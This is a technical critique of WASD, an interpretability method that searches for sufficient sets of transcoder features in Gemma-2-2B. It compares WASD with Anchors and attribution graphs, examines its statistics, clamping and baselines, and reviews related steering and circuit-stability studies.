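WASD, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for a set of units that would be enough to keep a token if the prompt changed. An attribution graph ranks units by their contribution to the token, and ADAG sorts them into groups, but neither identifies such a set. WASD adapts an older method called Anchors, which explains a classifier's decision using a few words of its input. It does not have Anchors' statistical guarantee or its fallback for when no short explanation exists.

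### Anchors: words that hold a prediction in place

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. Earlier methods explained such a rating by giving each word a weight. A positive weight for "not" may be accurate here, but a reader can't tell where else it applies, and it doesn't apply in "not good". An anchor is a rule with a clear scope. The anchor in this example covers only texts that contain both "not" and "bad", which the classifier will almost always rate as positive.

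Let f be the classifier, x the input and A a set of conditions that are true of x, such as "the text contains 'bad'". Let z be a random variant of x for which A still holds. Then

Precision(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ]

and A is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. To make the variants, they replace words outside the anchor with words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. The public code does something cruder by default. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, it goes through the words outside the anchor and replaces each with a meaningless placeholder with probability one half.

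Coverage measures how widely a rule applies:

Coverage(A) = P[ A holds for z ]

where z is now a random variant with no words held fixed. Lopardo and colleagues use the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor. In their example, the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" hold a positive restaurant review in place with a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the reviews contain all four. If several rules reach the threshold, Anchors prefers the one with the highest coverage. Adding a word can only lower coverage, so shorter rules tend to cover more, and the default code simply looks for the shortest.

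A rule can be precise but cover few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen cases from three datasets about income, reoffending and loans. Average precision was between 93% and 100%, but a single anchor covered only between 1% and 29% of the cases. They also asked 26 students to predict a model's output, or answer "I don't know" if they were unsure. For the income model, students attempted 43% of the cases after seeing one anchor and got all of them right, while after one explanation by weights they attempted 89% and got 68% right. For the reoffending model, they were about 98% correct with either kind of explanation. The income result shows that a clear scope helps people see whether a rule applies before they use it.

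### The guarantee and the fallback

The precision of a rule is an average over more variants than anyone can run, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Anchors therefore requires

P[ Precision(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05 in the experiments. The method keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. It accepts a rule when the lower bound rises above τ, rejects it when the upper bound falls below τ, and otherwise draws more variants. Clear cases need few samples, and borderline ones need many.

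The search builds rules one word at a time. At each step it tries adding each possible word to the current rule and looks for the extension with the highest precision. To save samples, it draws them only for the rule with the highest estimated precision and the other rule with the highest upper bound, until it can separate the two to within a tolerance of 0.1. A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best rules at each step.

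If no short rule works, the search can return a rule that fixes every word of x. The only variant this rule allows is x itself, so its precision is exactly 1. It is useless as an explanation, but it guarantees that a solution exists. An anchor can also be long without covering the whole input. When the income model gave one person a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, the anchor included nine of the person's twelve attributes. A long anchor is therefore a sign that the prediction was near the decision boundary.

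An anchor can also leave out something the classifier needs. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this can happen to words that occur many times. Suppose a classifier rates a review as positive only if it contains both "good" and "food", and the review has "good" five times and "food" once. With "food" held fixed, the random replacements remove all five copies of "good" in only one of 32 variants. The precision of "food" alone is 0.97, so the anchor omits "good". WASD can likewise leave out anything its variants rarely disturb, even if the output depends on it.

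### From words to activations

WASD replaces the words with predicates on units. Yu and colleagues look for the smallest set of predicates, called a rule, whose precision reaches their threshold of 0.9. They measure precision on the prompt's neighbourhood, which consists of the prompts made by deleting or replacing its words.

WASD computes precision with nearly the same formula as Anchors, but applies its conditions differently. Anchors keeps the words in the rule fixed and runs the model normally, while WASD may alter any word and intervenes in the model to make the rule true. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an edit changes "Dallas" to "Oakland". An anchor that includes the word "Dallas" would exclude this variant. WASD includes it and counts it as a failure if the model correctly answers "Sacramento", because the clamped units must still make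 the model write "Austin". High precision can therefore mean that the units override the prompt, which is useful for controlling a model but is weaker evidence about how it reached the original answer.

How often this happens depends on the edits, which Yu and colleagues leave largely unspecified. They don't limit the number of edits per prompt or say how they choose replacement words. Their definition allows only deletions and replacements, but one example of a perturbation in their experiments is adding a neutral prefix. A set that works when one word is changed may fail when three are, so precision values from different neighbourhoods aren't comparable.

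WASD also has no counterpart to coverage. In Anchors, brevity serves as a proxy for coverage because shorter rules apply to more texts. A WASD predicate requires an exact activation value, which an ordinary prompt will almost never produce, so even a rule with one predicate applies to almost no prompts unless someone sets the neuron to that value. Shortening a rule therefore makes it easier to read but doesn't make it apply more widely. Readers also can't tell whether a rule holds for a new prompt by reading the prompt, as the students could with anchors.

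### Setting the values

The first of WASD's two algorithms produces the candidate predicates. It generates edited prompts and runs Circuit Tracer, the tool for Anthropic's attribution graphs, on each. It records every unit's activation and its contribution to the output token. Each unit then gets one predicate:

activation required = λ × (highest activation recorded on any edited prompt)

The algorithm also stores the unit's average contribution, which determines its place in the queue. In the experiments, λ was 6.5. Suppose a unit has activations of 1, 2, 0 and 1 on four edited prompts and contributes 0.4, 0.8, 0 and 0.4 to the logit. Its predicate then requires an activation of 13, and its average contribution is 0.4.

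The required value is thus 6.5 times higher than the unit's highest value on those prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high λ can exaggerate the importance of a single unit and, in the extreme case, make the method show only which output that unit promotes. They chose λ by a grid search, which they describe in one place as maximising precision and in another as balancing precision against size. Neither criterion penalises unnatural values, and both tend to favour strong clamps if these let one unit keep the output unchanged on its own.

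In the earlier example, the token appears only if h1 + h2 is at least 2. Clamping h1 at its natural value of 1 gives a precision of one half, which correctly shows that h1 is not enough. Clamping it at 6.5 takes the sum past the threshold whatever the value of h2, so the precision is 1. WASD would then report h1 as a sufficient explanation of an output that required both units. Strong clamps can also hide how close a prediction was to the alternatives. Anchors needs a long rule when a prediction is barely ahead, whereas clamping a single unit at 6.5 times its maximum may be enough to secure the same prediction.

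Because the maximum comes from the edited prompts, the explanation may include a unit that was inactive on the original prompt. If such a unit reaches an activation of 2 on a single edited prompt, it gets the same predicate of 13. Its average contribution will probably be low, so the search will reach it late, but no rule excludes it.

WASD mostly cannot produce the opposite condition, that a unit stays off. For example, the unit B blocks the token but becomes active only on some edited prompts. The natural condition is "B = 0", which removes the block, but WASD instead produces the condition that B is at 6.5 times its highest activation, which makes the block stronger. It can produce "B = 0" only for units that were inactive on every recorded prompt, and then there is no evidence that those units matter.

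Yu and colleagues write that they fixed the units to "their original activation states" in their tests, which conflicts with the algorithm. They more likely used the scaled values, since they report λ = 6.5 for the same tests. The difference is important because, with λ = 1 and the values from the original prompt, a sufficient set would be a claim about a state the model was really in.

The ranking has a smaller ambiguity about which token a unit's contribution is measured on. Yu and colleagues define the contribution as the unit's effect on "the output token", but the function that extracts it takes only a prompt. If an edit changes the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the function may record the unit's contribution to "Sacramento". The average would then mix contributions to different tokens, unless the implementation always traces the original token. This can rank units poorly, but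 it can't make an insufficient set look sufficient, because the second algorithm tests precision separately.

### Adding and removing predicates

The second algorithm measures the precision without any clamps, then goes through the predicates from the highest average contribution to the lowest. It adds each predicate that raises the precision and discards the others, stopping when the precision reaches 0.9. It then tries removing each added predicate in turn and leaves it out if the precision stays at 0.9 or above.

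In the following invented run, units A, B and C are the first three in the queue.

| Step | Units clamped | Precision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.4 | continue |
| Add A | A | 0.7 | keep A |
| Add B | A and B | 0.7 | discard B |
| Add C | A and C | 0.9 | keep C, stop adding |
| Remove A | C | 0.9 | leave A out |
| Remove C | none | 0.4 | keep C |

The result is C alone. A had the highest contribution and raised the precision more than C did, but it is not in the explanation because C makes it unnecessary. The attributions determine only the order of the tests. This is an advantage over taking the top few units of an attribution graph, which would have included both A and B.

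The run also shows why pruning is needed. The search adds A before it tests C, which suffices without A. If C had been first in the queue, the search would have stopped after one test.

If the output stays the same under 90% of the edits without any clamps, the final set is empty, because the definition then requires no conditions. The search may add a predicate first, but pruning removes it. An empty set doesn't explain why the model produced the token. Anchors avoids empty answers by requiring at least one word.

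### Two units that work only together

The algorithm as written doesn't support Yu and colleagues' claim that the search is "guaranteed to converge" on a set that reaches the threshold. Their reason for the claim is that the candidates include units for all input tokens.

Suppose a model writes the token only if the product of two units, P and Q, is large enough. Both units are active on 40% of the edited prompts, where the token appears, and both are zero on the other 60%. Clamping only one of them changes nothing on that 60%, because the product is still zero. Clamping both produces the token on every prompt.

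| Units clamped | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4 |
| P | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.4 |
| P and Q | 1.0 |

The search tests P first, finds no improvement, and discards it. It then does the same with Q, so it never tests the two together. If no other unit helps, it reaches the end of the queue with an empty set and a precision of 0.4. The algorithm has no check at this point, so it returns the empty set.

The large λ doesn't help the search here because the model multiplies P and Q, and no value of P can make up for a Q of zero. It would help if the model added them, since one strongly clamped unit could then make up for the other. Transformers multiply activations in gated MLP blocks and when they compute attention patterns, so this case is plausible, though nobody knows how often it makes WASD fail in practice.

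Anchors doesn't get stuck like this because it extends its rules whether or not the precision rises. If P ties with other candidates and remains among the ten best rules, the next step adds Q and finds the pair. If P drops out, the search may miss the pair but can still go on to longer rules, up to the whole input. WASD could do the same, but it would need many more tests. Retrying discarded predicates after each successful addition would take fewer tests, but it wouldn't help with P and Q, because neither succeeds alone.

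Even a search that tried every combination might not reach 0.9, because WASD has no equivalent of the whole input. Clamping all the candidates sets every unit to 6.5 times its maximum, including units that promote other tokens, so it doesn't restore the model's original state. Even if the units were clamped to their original values, the edited words would keep their own embeddings and still affect the attention patterns. A long enough list of predicates may well preserve the output on most prompts, but this isn't guaranteed and has to be tested.

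### Short, but not necessarily the shortest

Yu and colleagues concede that their search may end in a local optimum. Suppose the predicates E, F and G are queued in that order. The precision is 0.4 without clamps, 0.7 with E, 0.6 with F, 0.9 with both E and F, and 0.95 with G alone. The search adds E, then F, and stops before testing G. Pruning keeps both E and F because neither is enough alone, so the result has two predicates although G alone would be enough.

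A set that pruning can't shorten is irreducible, but not necessarily the smallest sufficient set. WASD doesn't guarantee irreducibility, because it tries each removal only once, in order. Clamping a unit can lower precision, so a removal that failed at first may succeed after another predicate is removed. A single pass would be enough if clamping more units never lowered precision.

Showing that a sufficient set of three conditions is the smallest requires ruling out every set of one or two. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs, and each would need its own precision estimate. Researchers have done such exhaustive checks, or replaced them with proofs, only on small networks.

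### How many edited prompts are enough

Like Anchors, WASD estimates precision from a sample, but it compares the estimate with 0.9 without using confidence bounds. Yu and colleagues don't report how many edited prompts they use for each estimate.

If the true precision is exactly 0.9 and the edits are independent, the probability that the token stays the same under all n edits is 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.052 for n = 28 and 0.047 for n = 29. So it takes 29 edited prompts to support a precision of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence if the token never changes, and 46 if it changes once.

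WASD stops when the token survives on 90 of 100 prompts, an estimated precision of 0.9. An estimate of exactly 0.9 can't show that the true precision is at least 0.9 at any sample size, because the lower confidence bound is always below the estimate. With 90 of 100, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94. The token would have to survive on at least 96 of the 100 prompts to show with 95% confidence that the precision is 0.9 or more.

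The search makes the problem worse because it tests many sets and stops at the first that passes. A set with a true precision of 0.85 has a 40% chance of keeping the token on at least 18 of 20 prompts. If the search tries five such sets, each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%.

Random error also affects which predicates the search adds. If each test uses new prompts, a unit with no effect will appear to raise the precision almost half the time. Pruning may remove it later, but by then it may have helped the search reach the threshold too early. Using the same prompts for every test prevents this error, because a unit with no effect then leaves the estimate unchanged. But the search can then choose units that happen to suit those prompts and work less well on others.

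The simplest remedy is to test the finished set again on new prompts. Yu and colleagues alter the prompts after finding the units, and if these alterations are independent of the earlier ones, the selection effect doesn't bias the average precision they report. But an accurate average over thousands of explanations doesn't certify any single explanation, as the Anchors guarantee is meant to do.

Drawing more samples would take longer. Yu and colleagues report an average of 37.9 seconds for the attribution graph and another 43.85 seconds for sampling, with eight graphics processors working in parallel. The first algorithm needs a graph for every edited prompt, and the 37.9 seconds seem to be for only one graph. If so, tracing 29 edited prompts one after another would take about 18 minutes.

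### Which position, and which neuron

A predicate consists of a unit and a value. It doesn't include a token position, although a unit has a separate activation at every position in the prompt. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, a feature at two positions is two nodes. The public library for these graphs also requires a position for every intervention. One example by Hanna and colleagues sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3 only.

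Applying a WASD predicate requires choosing where to clamp the unit. Keeping the original position is difficult because deleting the first word of the prompt moves every later word one place to the left. Clamping at the last position is simple but may be wrong for a unit whose activation matters at "Dallas". Clamping at every position avoids both problems but requires 12 interventions per predicate on a 12-token prompt.

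The choice of token positions can change both the strength and the meaning of the test. Hanna and colleagues redirected one answer by changing the Texas features only at the position of "Dallas". To make Gemma-2-2B continue a Spanish prompt in English, they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values at every position after the start marker, including those the model generated. The first intervention tests a fact that the model uses at one point in the text, while the second imposes a condition on the whole text. Two WASD explanations with one predicate each could differ in the same way and still have the same size.

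In the terms used here, a WASD predicate is almost certainly a condition on a feature, although Yu and colleagues also call their units neurons and define them as the neurons of the language model f. They take the activations and contributions from Circuit Tracer, whose nodes are transcoder features. Hanna and colleagues describe these features as "neurons of auxiliary models" and list support for the model's own MLP neurons as a possible addition to their library. Yu and colleagues also write that a neuron in the replacement model often represents only a single feature, which fits transcoder features much better than the model's own neurons.

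A single cross-layer feature can write to the outputs of many MLP blocks, so a clamp on it can change all of them. If the feature has an activation of 1 on an edited prompt and the predicate requires 13, the clamp adds 12 times everything the feature writes at an activation of 1. This makes it less surprising that one or two predicates can keep an output unchanged than it would be if each predicate applied to a single neuron.

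The explanation also depends on the transcoder. For Gemma-2-2B, the model in the experiments, Hanna and colleagues list one set of per-layer transcoders and two sets of cross-layer ones, and Yu and colleagues don't say which they used. A unit's number identifies it only within its own set of transcoders. To check or reuse a sufficient set, a reader therefore needs the language model, the same transcoder, and the list of units with their values.

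## WASD tested against attribution graphs

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on Gemma-2-2B against the attribution graphs that supply its candidate units. The sets of units WASD chose kept the output unchanged about twice as often as the graphs' highest-ranked units, and they contained fewer units. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret because WASD chooses its units by the same score used in the comparison, and the test clamps units far above their normal activations.

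### Results on two datasets

Researchers use SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, to test whether a model recognises positive and negative opinions. CounterFact contains short factual statements for a model to complete. Yu and colleagues used 1,820 sentences from SST-2 and 2,191 from CounterFact. For the baseline, they ran Circuit Tracer, clamped the 3, 5 or 10 units with the highest attribution, and amplified them by a tuned factor so that both methods had strong clamps.

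| Units clamped | SST-2: precision | SST-2: size | CounterFact: precision | CounterFact: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 46.37% | 3 | 48.04% | 3 |
| Circuit Tracer, top 5 | 40.88% | 5 | 48.69% | 5 |
| Circuit Tracer, top 10 | 30.95% | 10 | 50.33% | 10 |
| WASD | 91.92% | 1.53 | 92.60% | 2.82 |

On CounterFact, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±3.3 percentage points for the baseline and ±0.7 points for WASD, so the small rise between 3 and 10 units could be due to chance.

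On SST-2, clamping more of the units that contributed most to a token lowers precision from 46% to 31%. This fall is more surprising, because the extra clamps ought to protect the token better. The clamps themselves probably cause some of the drop. Each amplified unit writes several times its usual amount to the residual stream, and ten of them together may push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. WASD mostly avoids this because it discards any unit that doesn't raise the precision.

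This makes two missing rows important. The first would show the precision with nothing clamped. If the token survives 60% of the edits without clamping, then clamping the top 3 units lowered precision on SST-2, and their score of 46% is little evidence of whether they were the right units. The second would show a baseline of one or two units. WASD needs only 1.53 units on average for SST-2, and the baseline improves as it gets smaller, so its best size may be one that Yu and colleagues didn't try.

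As of early October 2026, nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment. Yu and colleagues list the work only as a preprint.

### Only WASD selects for precision

WASD stops adding units once the precision reaches 0.9, so an average precision of about 0.92 mostly shows that the search tends to reach its target. The average doesn't measure how often the search failed. If 95% of the searches ended at a precision of 0.95 and the rest at 0.33, the average would also be about 0.92. The share of prompts for which WASD found a sufficient set would be more informative.

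Circuit Tracer ranks units by attribution and never tests precision, so the baseline was almost bound to lose.

The best reply is that the experiment was meant to show this. People who read an attribution graph naturally treat its top few units as the reason for the output, and the table gives evidence that those units are usually not sufficient for it, even when amplified. WASD also takes its candidates from the same tool, which suggests that testing sets of units adds something beyond ranking them. I think this reply succeeds for the narrow claim that attribution rank is a poor guide to sufficiency. But Yu and colleagues also conclude that their explanations are more faithful, and the experiment doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense, since they didn't ablate the rest of the model.

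People also don't normally use these graphs to list the top units. Hanna and colleagues, for example, assembled their Texas group by hand from six features spread over layers 4 to 20. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason to expect little from a top-k list. It compared ways of choosing features for steering and found that taking those with the highest statistical scores was consistently suboptimal. Those scores differ from attributions because they measure how closely a feature's activation tracks a behaviour, but the practice of taking the top of a list is the same.

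A stronger baseline would clamp every unit in order of attribution, starting with the highest, until precision reached 0.9. Comparing the number of units it clamps with the number WASD clamps at equal precision would show how much WASD gains by discarding and pruning units. If ten amplified units do disrupt the model, this baseline might never reach 0.9 on some prompts, which would favour WASD.

### Forcing a token is not explaining it

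When a unit is clamped at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, high precision shows that the unit can force the token. But explaining the original output requires showing that the unit helped produce the token at its original activation.

Steering experiments show how much what activates a feature can differ from how the feature affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studies sparse autoencoder features in two sizes of Gemma-2, including the 2B model used for WASD, and gives each feature two scores. The input score is high if the tokens that activate the feature most are also the tokens its output promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes one of the tokens it promotes a likely continuation of the neutral text "In my experience,". The amplification adds ten times the largest feature activation on that text.

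One feature in layer 22, which promotes "hair", had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When it was amplified moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength the model just repeated "hair". Amplifying the feature forced the word into a text that had nothing to do with hair, so measuring only that effect would not explain why the model writes "hair" where the word belongs.

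Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer and found that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tend to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and the pattern reverses in the last third. A search that clamps units strongly and rewards them for keeping a token will therefore tend to favour late features that promote the token directly.

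For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a search might return a single late feature that promotes "Austin". That feature would be a sufficient set, but it would explain very little because it wouldn't show what activated the feature. The attribution graph at least includes the Texas features that feed into it, whereas WASD would drop them as soon as the late feature was enough. The layers of the units that WASD selected would indicate how common this is.

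One good reply is that clamping a unit at its natural level may be too weak to reveal that it mattered, just as Anthropic's researchers suspected that setting features to zero was too weak. Another is that the baseline did poorly even with amplification. If any prominent unit could hold a token in place when amplified enough, the top 3 units would have scored much higher than 46% and 48%, so the choice of units matters even with strong clamps.

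Neither reply shows that the chosen units produced the original output. A simple check would be to clamp the units in WASD's sets at their values on the original prompt. If precision stayed near 92%, the criticism would no longer hold. If it fell to the level without clamping, the 92% would be due to the amplification. Some sets would presumably need more units at natural values, and their size would be better evidence about the original computation than the average of 1.53.

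### Controls that would separate the two

The comparison doesn't include random or matched units as controls. Random units would be a weak control because few of them promote the token, so matched units would be more informative. For each unit in a WASD set, one could pick another from the same layer that promotes the same token about equally strongly but was inactive on the original prompt, and clamp it at 6.5 times its own maximum on other text. If the matched units preserved the output just as well, WASD would be finding units that can produce the token, whether or not they did so on the original prompt.

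Other studies in this field have used such controls. When Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores from their sample, the average number of steered words per text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. They then removed the same number of features at random, repeating this ten times, and found no significant improvement. This showed that the gain came from selecting features by score and not from having fewer features.

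*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) goes further by testing whether groups of neurons are both necessary and sufficient within a range of layers. It groups neurons that often receive high attribution on the same prompts, then tests each group on held-out data. It also compares its attribution scores with random baselines and with neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. The top 40 neurons on arithmetic prompts included between 61% and 93% of those known neurons. A necessity test for WASD would ablate the selected units on the original prompt and check whether the model stops producing the token. A unit that was inactive on that prompt would fail this test.

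### Stability depends on the size of the set

To measure stability, Yu and colleagues ran each method on a prompt with and without a short neutral prefix, then computed the Jaccard distance between the two explanations. A lower distance means the method is more stable.

| Units | SST-2 | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer, top 5 | 0.190 ± 0.076 | 0.250 ± 0.035 |
| Circuit Tracer, top 10 | 0.052 ± 0.037 | 0.260 ± 0.029 |
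| WASD | 0.048 ± 0.056 | 0.103 ± 0.032 |

On SST-2, WASD and the top 10 units are indistinguishable, since they differ by 0.004 and both intervals are many times wider than that. On CounterFact, WASD is clearly more stable.

These averages are hard to compare across sizes, because the same change counts for more in a smaller set. Suppose an explanation has n units and s of them are replaced by others. The two versions then share n − s units and have n + s units between them, so

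Jaccard distance = 1 − (n − s)/(n + s) = 2s/(n + s)

With one unit replaced, this gives:

| Units in the explanation | Jaccard distance after one replacement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 |

WASD's short explanations are thus at a disadvantage whenever a unit changes, so its result on SST-2 is better than it looks. If all its sets had one unit, a distance of 0.048 would mean that the explanation changed on about 5% of the prompts. For a list of ten, a distance of 0.052 would result if a single unit changed on about 29% of the prompts. By this count, WASD changes its explanation much less often. But when a one-unit set changes, nothing of the old explanation remains, while a list of ten that changes by one unit keeps the other nine.

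Comparing sets of similar size avoids the problem. On CounterFact, WASD's sets average 2.82 units and have a distance of 0.103. The baseline with 3 units has a distance of 0.212 ± 0.041, about twice as large. This comparison is the best evidence that WASD is more stable than the baseline.

WASD's advantage may come from averaging rather than from its search for sufficiency. It ranks candidates by averages over many edited prompts, and averages vary less than single measurements. If the baseline used a single graph of one prompt, some of its instability is noise, and a top-3 list based on averaged contributions might do as well as WASD. Testing this would take little extra work because WASD already computes the averages.

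A low distance could also arise because WASD gives nearly the same explanation for many different prompts. A sentiment task has few possible answers, so one late unit that promotes the word "positive" might be sufficient for every favourable review. One could test this by measuring the distance between explanations of different prompts with the same answer. Stability under a prefix is more impressive if that distance is large. CounterFact has more varied answers, and WASD's sets are larger and less stable there, which is consistent with this possibility.

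The opposite problem is that the Jaccard distance treats any two distinct units as equally different. Sparse models often split one concept into several closely related features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering* reports that features similar to the direction a simple classifier finds for a behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If a prefix makes WASD swap one such feature for another, a single-feature explanation gets the worst possible score even though the old and new explanations are nearly equivalent.

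The experiment is also small, with only six prefixes: "As we all know,", "Note that,", "In fact,", "Fact:", "Text:" and "Input:". Yu and colleagues tried them in random order until one left the model's output unchanged. It makes sense to require the same output, since a different output should have a different explanation. But this means that a prompt whose output changes easily is tested only with a prefix too mild to change it.

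The confidence intervals suggest that the stability figures come from few prompts. Values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.048 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.21. If the interval of ± 0.056 follows the usual formula, it must be based on fewer than 60 independent cases, far short of the 1,820 sentences. For WASD on CounterFact, the same calculation gives at most about 350 cases.

Adding harmless prefixes to the prompt is a sensible minimum test. An explanation would be of little use if it changed when someone wrote "Text:" in front of the prompt, and WASD's explanations usually didn't change. Méloux and colleagues use a more demanding bootstrap test, which resamples the prompts used to find a circuit.

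### Making English prompts continue in Chinese

Yu and colleagues also tried to use WASD to control the model. They set the requirement "Ensure the model's output remains in Chinese" and gave WASD four unfinished Chinese sentences. In English, these are:

- The capital of the country where Shanghai is located is
- A journey of a thousand miles,
- The ocean with the largest body of water on Earth is
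- Apples, bananas, and oranges all belong to

They then clamped the units that WASD had found while Gemma-2-2B completed English prompts from CounterFact. For comparison, they clamped units that Circuit Tracer had found on the same four sentences, and separately tried asking for Chinese in the prompt.

FastText, a program that identifies languages, determined how many completions were in Chinese. LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from different languages in one space, measured how similar the completion was to the English prompt. The last measure, perplexity, was computed with another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and is lower when the text is more predictable to that model.

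| Method | Completions in Chinese | LaBSE similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASD | 89.4% | 0.287 ± 0.023 | 251 ± 54 |
| Prompting | 60.4% | 0.244 ± 0.032 | 1,162 ± 1,310 |
| Circuit Tracer | 14.8% | 0.218 ± 0.032 | 332 ± 114 |

Unlike the main comparison, this test rules out the possibility that the units scored well merely because they suited a particular set of edits, since the English prompts played no part in the search and have little in common with the four Chinese sentences. The effect also extends beyond a single token. The 89.4% result is convincing evidence that WASD can find units that control a behaviour.

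The Chinese clamping experiment is less useful as evidence about explanation. A unit that promotes Chinese characters will make the model write Chinese if the clamp is strong enough, just as the feature for "hair" made it write about hair. To test whether the model relies on these units when it writes Chinese without the clamp, one would have to turn them off on Chinese prompts and see whether it switches language. Hanna and colleagues came close to this in their Spanish-to-English experiment, but they reversed a group of 13 features for Spanish or non-English text, in layers 17 to 25, instead of turning them off.

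Their experiment also suggests that a graph can do better than 14.8%. The units that contribute most to "Beijing" after the first Chinese sentence probably include some for Beijing and for capitals, which are unrelated to the choice of language. A person looking at the graph would leave those out and keep the language features. The requirement about Chinese guided WASD, but a plain attribution ranking can't separate the language of an answer from its content.

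Switching a model's language may also be an easy test. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched it by changing one feature, without searching for sufficient sets. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and picked the sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two languages. As the model continued English prompts, they raised one feature by that average difference, to about its usual level on Chinese text. With the best feature and layer, Gemma-2-9B continued 97.8% of 500 English prompts in Chinese. Prompting achieved 35.6%, even with the version of the model trained to follow instructions.

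The models and prompts differ, so comparing 97.8% with 89.4% doesn't show which method is better. Chou and colleagues also chose the feature and layer based on their results, which makes their figure somewhat optimistic. But their experiment confirms that changing a few features can work better than an instruction, without using values far outside the normal range. A useful follow-up would test WASD's units at their natural level on Chinese text.

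The other two measures support WASD less clearly. The interval for prompting's perplexity extends below zero, which is impossible for a perplexity, so a few extreme completions probably dominate the average. Yu and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that the text had badly degenerated, but the difference between prompting and WASD is well within the uncertainty, as is the difference between Circuit Tracer and WASD. WASD's perplexity of 251 means that Qwen's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 251 tokens, so WASD's completions are not obviously fluent either.

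WASD's similarity score is higher than Circuit Tracer's by more than chance would explain, and slightly higher than prompting's. It is unclear which completions the scores cover. Chou and colleagues counted every completion in the wrong language as zero and still got an average of 0.509 for Chinese. Yu and colleagues can't have done this, because only 14.8% of Circuit Tracer's completions were in Chinese, and those would have to score about 1.47 out of a maximum of 1 to produce its average of 0.218. Circuit Tracer's score must therefore come either largely from text that isn't Chinese or only from the few completions that are, and in both cases it is a poor comparison for WASD's.

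Yu and colleagues interpret their score of 0.287 as a sign that the model kept the facts and meaning of the prompts. Similarity between a prompt and its completion can't establish that, because a completion that names the wrong city in Chinese may be about as similar to the prompt as one that names the right city. CounterFact includes the correct answers, so one could check how often the Chinese completion contains the right answer and compare this with how often the model gets it right in English.

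## How much circuits change with new data, new wording or new settings

WASD's short lists of units mostly stayed the same when Yu and colleagues put "Text:" or "In fact," in front of a prompt. Méloux and colleagues tested larger changes on a different kind of explanation, circuits that a search extracts from a whole set of prompts. These circuits often changed considerably when the search used a different sample of the same prompts. Later work suggests that the method causes only part of this variation, because a model may process differently worded prompts in different ways.

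### A circuit as an estimate from a sample

Researchers usually want a circuit for a task, such as choosing the right form of a verb, and not for one prompt. They score every component on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the components with the highest averages. The quantity they are after is

μ(e) = the average of S(e) over all prompts of this kind

where S(e) is the effect of replacing component e's value on a prompt with its value on a corrupted prompt. In practice, they only have the average over their own dataset. Another dataset would give slightly different averages, and a component near the cut-off might then enter or leave the circuit.

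Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of which was trained to follow instructions. The tasks were verb agreement, the "John gave a drink to" task that Wang and colleagues had studied, and completing a range of years with a later year. The circuits consist of edges, which are connections between attention heads, whole MLP blocks, the input and the logits, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The results therefore apply to much coarser parts of the model than neurons or features.

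They first measured how much each edge's effect varied between prompts, before any averaging. For two of the tasks in GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt, then divided the standard deviation of each edge's effects by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5. It was often above 1 when they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that multiplies the change in activation by the gradient.

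The exact effects involve no estimation, so they vary because the edges matter more on some prompts than on others, not because of measurement error. For example, an edge that has the same effect on four fifths of the prompts and no effect on the rest has a coefficient of variation of 0.5.

A circuit can be stable even when effects vary between prompts, because averaging reduces the variation. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average is 1/√1000 of the mean, or about 3%. The circuit will still change if many edges have averages close to the cut-off, or if the dataset is small. The coefficient also exaggerates the problem for edges whose average effect is near zero, and those edges rarely enter a circuit.

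### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

To test whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, to find them. They ran the search on each of 100 bootstrap datasets drawn from the original prompts, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, where 1 means the circuits are identical.

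| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verbs, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
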